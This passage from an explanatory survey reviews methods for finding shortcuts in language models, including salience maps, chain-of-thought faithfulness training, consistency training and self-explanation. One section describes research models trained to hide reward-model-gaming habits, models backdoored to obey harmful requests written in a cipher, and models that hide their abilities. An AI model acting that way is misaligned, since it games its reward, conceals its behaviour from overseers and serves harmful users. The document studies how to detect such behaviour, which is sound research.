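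The planted tokens were also easier to interpret than most annotation artifacts. "#0" has no meaning, so a high score for it is clearly a sign of a shortcut. A high score for "nobody" is ambiguous, because the word may also be needed for a sound comparison of the sentences. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that salience doesn't reveal a model's logic or how words interact. They also left out word overlap, because people would struggle to recognise it from a dozen highlighted words.

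### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the planting test, the researchers know which token to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

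Salience maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but often also when a model did not. The researchers measured how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was between 0.47 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.41 and 0.81 for models that did not. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that these methods respond to how conspicuous a feature is and not to how informative it is for the task, which would explain the false positives. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

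If the images don't contain the tag, no map can highlight it, and a user could only notice that the maps look odd. For three of the four salience methods, the maps of tag-reliant and normal models were only weakly similar on such images, so they did differ, but a user with a single model has no normal one to compare it with.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had not been warned, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been told about possible cues, the median was below 3 only for those using a concept-based method, which measures how much a model depends on a concept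 the user names.

These were image models, but text has similar problems. A reader would probably be suspicious if "Spielberg" were highlighted in a film review, but could accept "nobody" as a reasonable sign of a contradiction. The length of a hypothesis is hard to highlight, like the blur, because it isn't contained in any single word. Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that existing evaluations of such methods have serious weaknesses and that some of the methods may detect unknown cues after all.

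Other methods search for unknown cues more directly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts and are trained on several datasets at once. It breaks down the model's internal activations into features that people can interpret, trains the classifier again with one dataset left out at a time, and calculates for each feature

retention = the smallest value of (weight without a dataset / weight with all datasets).

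Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without dataset A and 0.2 without dataset B. Its retention is 0.1, so its weight depends on B. Email formatting might be such a feature if all the emails came from one dataset. This method would probably miss negation in NLI, because both SNLI and MultiNLI have that artifact and leaving out one would not remove it.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much a classifier relies on an image and on its accompanying text, and compares this with what is normal for a reference group of inputs. The method flagged 73.8% of the cases in which a model followed a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms. However, it requires a reference group without the shortcut, which nobody has when an artifact runs through the whole dataset.

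### What each method needs

| Method | Model weights | A suspected cue | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a CoT | No | No, but the model has to mention the cue | No |
| Comparing predictions before and after an edit | No | Yes, although a program can propose cues, as in UNMASK | Yes |
| Gradient-based salience | Yes | Not to calculate the scores, but usually to interpret them | No |
| LIME | No | As for gradient-based salience | Yes, produced automatically |
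| Concept-based methods | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking the training examples that most influenced a prediction | Yes, and the training data | Yes, to choose an input that contains it | No |
| Leaving out one dataset at a time | Yes, and several datasets | No | No |

Reading a CoT takes the least effort, and it can draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought of, as some explanations did with the trigger word "random". But neither a CoT nor salience alone can confirm that the model used the cue. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared salience scores for features inside GPT-2 with the effects of changing those features directly. They found that a method's ability to rank features by importance needs to be checked separately from its ability to tell which label a feature favours, and they warn that agreement between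 salience methods can't replace an intervention. It is therefore best to use CoTs and salience scores to find possible shortcuts, then test them with edits.

### Training a model to admit that a hint changed its answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict how it would answer a changed question. In their main experiments, they add a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to a two-option question, and the model answers with and without it. A second model, the simulator, predicts the answer without the hint from the hinted question, the reasoning and the hinted answer. The reasoning counts as faithful if this prediction is right, so it has to reveal when the hint changed the answer and must not suggest a change when there was none.

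When the simulator is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. For an answer that the hint changed, the new version first argues for the original answer, then says that the model will switch because of the hint. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely by minimizing

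loss = −R × log p(faithful) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful)),

where p is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and its answer. The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning corrects or misleads a simulator compared with one that sees only the answer. Nothing in this formula penalizes following the hint, so a trained model may defer to professors as often as before.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer but justified it by calling the act minor. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

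On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of hint-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Hase and Potts also combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in one score:

G-mean = √( detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ).

It rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The SNLI detection rates imply a larger rise, of at least 57 points, so the figures are slightly inconsistent, but the improvement is large either way. Prompting for faithful reasoning helped far less. Even a full description of the test raised another model's score by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

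#### How far the training carries over

The gains carried over to six kinds of hint that the model had not seen in training. On MMLU questions with those hints, the G-mean reached 81%. A smaller model trained on MMLU also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets.

Training helped little with hints *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Although the training included these hints, Qwen3-235B's score on them rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on ordinary hints rose from 34% to 72%. Learning to report hints also didn't help with more general changes to a question, so Hase and Potts had to train separate models for those. On SNLI, such a change might place a man with a backpack on a mountain trail and ask again whether he is hiking. Access to the reasoning improved the simulator's accuracy on these questions by 1.5 points before training and 2.4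 points after.

Another experiment by Hase and Potts is closer to the problem with annotation artifacts. They put the hint only in the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a hint. It couldn't know which kind to expect, so it guessed. They conclude that the method works less well when a model can't tell which features it needs to explain. The word "nobody" may put a model in a similar position, because it is an ordinary word in the hypothesis and nothing in the prompt marks it as a cue.

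All the cues in these experiments were hints in the prompt. Some of the models were trained on SNLI, but Hase and Potts did not test whether the models' reasoning would cite SNLI's own artifacts. One could adapt the method by rewording a hypothesis to remove "nobody" and using the result as the changed question. But rewording would probably change far fewer answers than the training hints, which changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, so there would be few examples from which a model could learn to admit using the shortcut.

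### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. It aims to remove the model's reliance on the cue rather than make the model disclose it. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One trains the model on its own answers to prompts without cues, two make its internal activity similar with and without the cue, and one uses rewards to equalize how often it gives the answer the cue suggests.

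All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint, but also less likely to follow a correct one, by about the same amount. A useful fix would have kept most of the influence of correct hints. This side effect isn't surprising, because a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring the hint, and 80% of the hints in training were wrong. Two attempts to take the hint's correctness into account did not solve the problem and mostly weakened the whole effect.

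The effect also depended on the hint's position, which in training was always before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, the two methods that act on internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. They also tested a few attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that were known to carry hints to the answer. Resetting these heads to their state without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads, so the training had weakened the route from hint to answer but not removed it.

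These models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would disclose the remaining influence. It also used only hints in the prompt. The lack of selectivity would matter even more for a word like "nobody", which a good NLI classifier needs. If training weakened the word's influence in general, the model would make fewer mistakes about the empty hall but more about the hall full of dancers.

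### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to answer three types of question about a model: what a feature in its activations represents, how its output would change if part of its activations changed, and how its answer would change without part of the input. For the last type, MMLU questions included a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what.

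| Explaining model | Fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers did change. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over Llama after training to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that other models lack. On this task, that information may just be Qwen's answer without the hint, which Qwen can get by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess it. Qwen also did better than Llama when the question was about changes to Qwen's activations (64% against 54%), where this method isn't available.

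The training changes only the explaining model, and the decisions it explains are those of a fixed, earlier copy. The prompt also names the part of the input to remove, so the explaining model doesn't have to find the cue. For NLI, an equivalent question would be whether the label would change without the word "nobody", which someone would think to ask only if they already suspected that word. Li and colleagues did not test cues learned from labelled data. They advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

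### Reporting what a model learned in training

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rules that models had learned in training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits. About a hundred of them followed a simple decision rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The researchers then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes any of the copies describe its habit when asked a general question. This goes further than asking a model to rate attributes that the prompt already lists.

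The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had built. One had learned 52 habits meant to earn high scores from a reward model and had been trained to hide them. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them disclosed that they complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher, which is the trigger that someone looking for a shortcut would most need to know. The adapter also produces false reports. It described models as hiding their abilities in 15.8% of responses even when they weren't, compared with 33.0% for two models that were.

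Most of the habits came from imitating a model that had been told to behave a certain way, not from labels that happened to correlate with a word. The reports also describe general habits, not individual decisions.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, worked on individual labels, including labels for SNLI pairs. They blanked out each word of an input in turn and measured the influence of word w on the predicted label y as

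influence(w) = p(y | full text) − p(y | text without w).

They then trained models to name the most influential word after giving the label. To test the models on new examples, they blanked out the word each model named and measured how often the label changed. On SNLI, this rate rose from 20% to 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 18% to 30% for a 13-billion-parameter model. On news articles, it fell from 25% to 20% for the smaller model.

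A low share doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because often no single word decides the label. Even when the researchers blanked out the word with the highest measured influence, the sentiment label changed in only about a third of cases. Like salience, the test doesn't separate words the label should depend on from words it shouldn't.

Doi and colleagues planted no shortcut, so their results don't show whether a model would name a word that shouldn't affect the label. Researchers could plant one with Bastings and colleagues' method, by fine-tuning a model on reviews in which "#0" determines the label. They could then train the model to name influential words, using only examples without "#0", and check whether it names "#0" when that token decides the label. To test CoT as well, they would need to repeat the experiment with the reasoning before the label.
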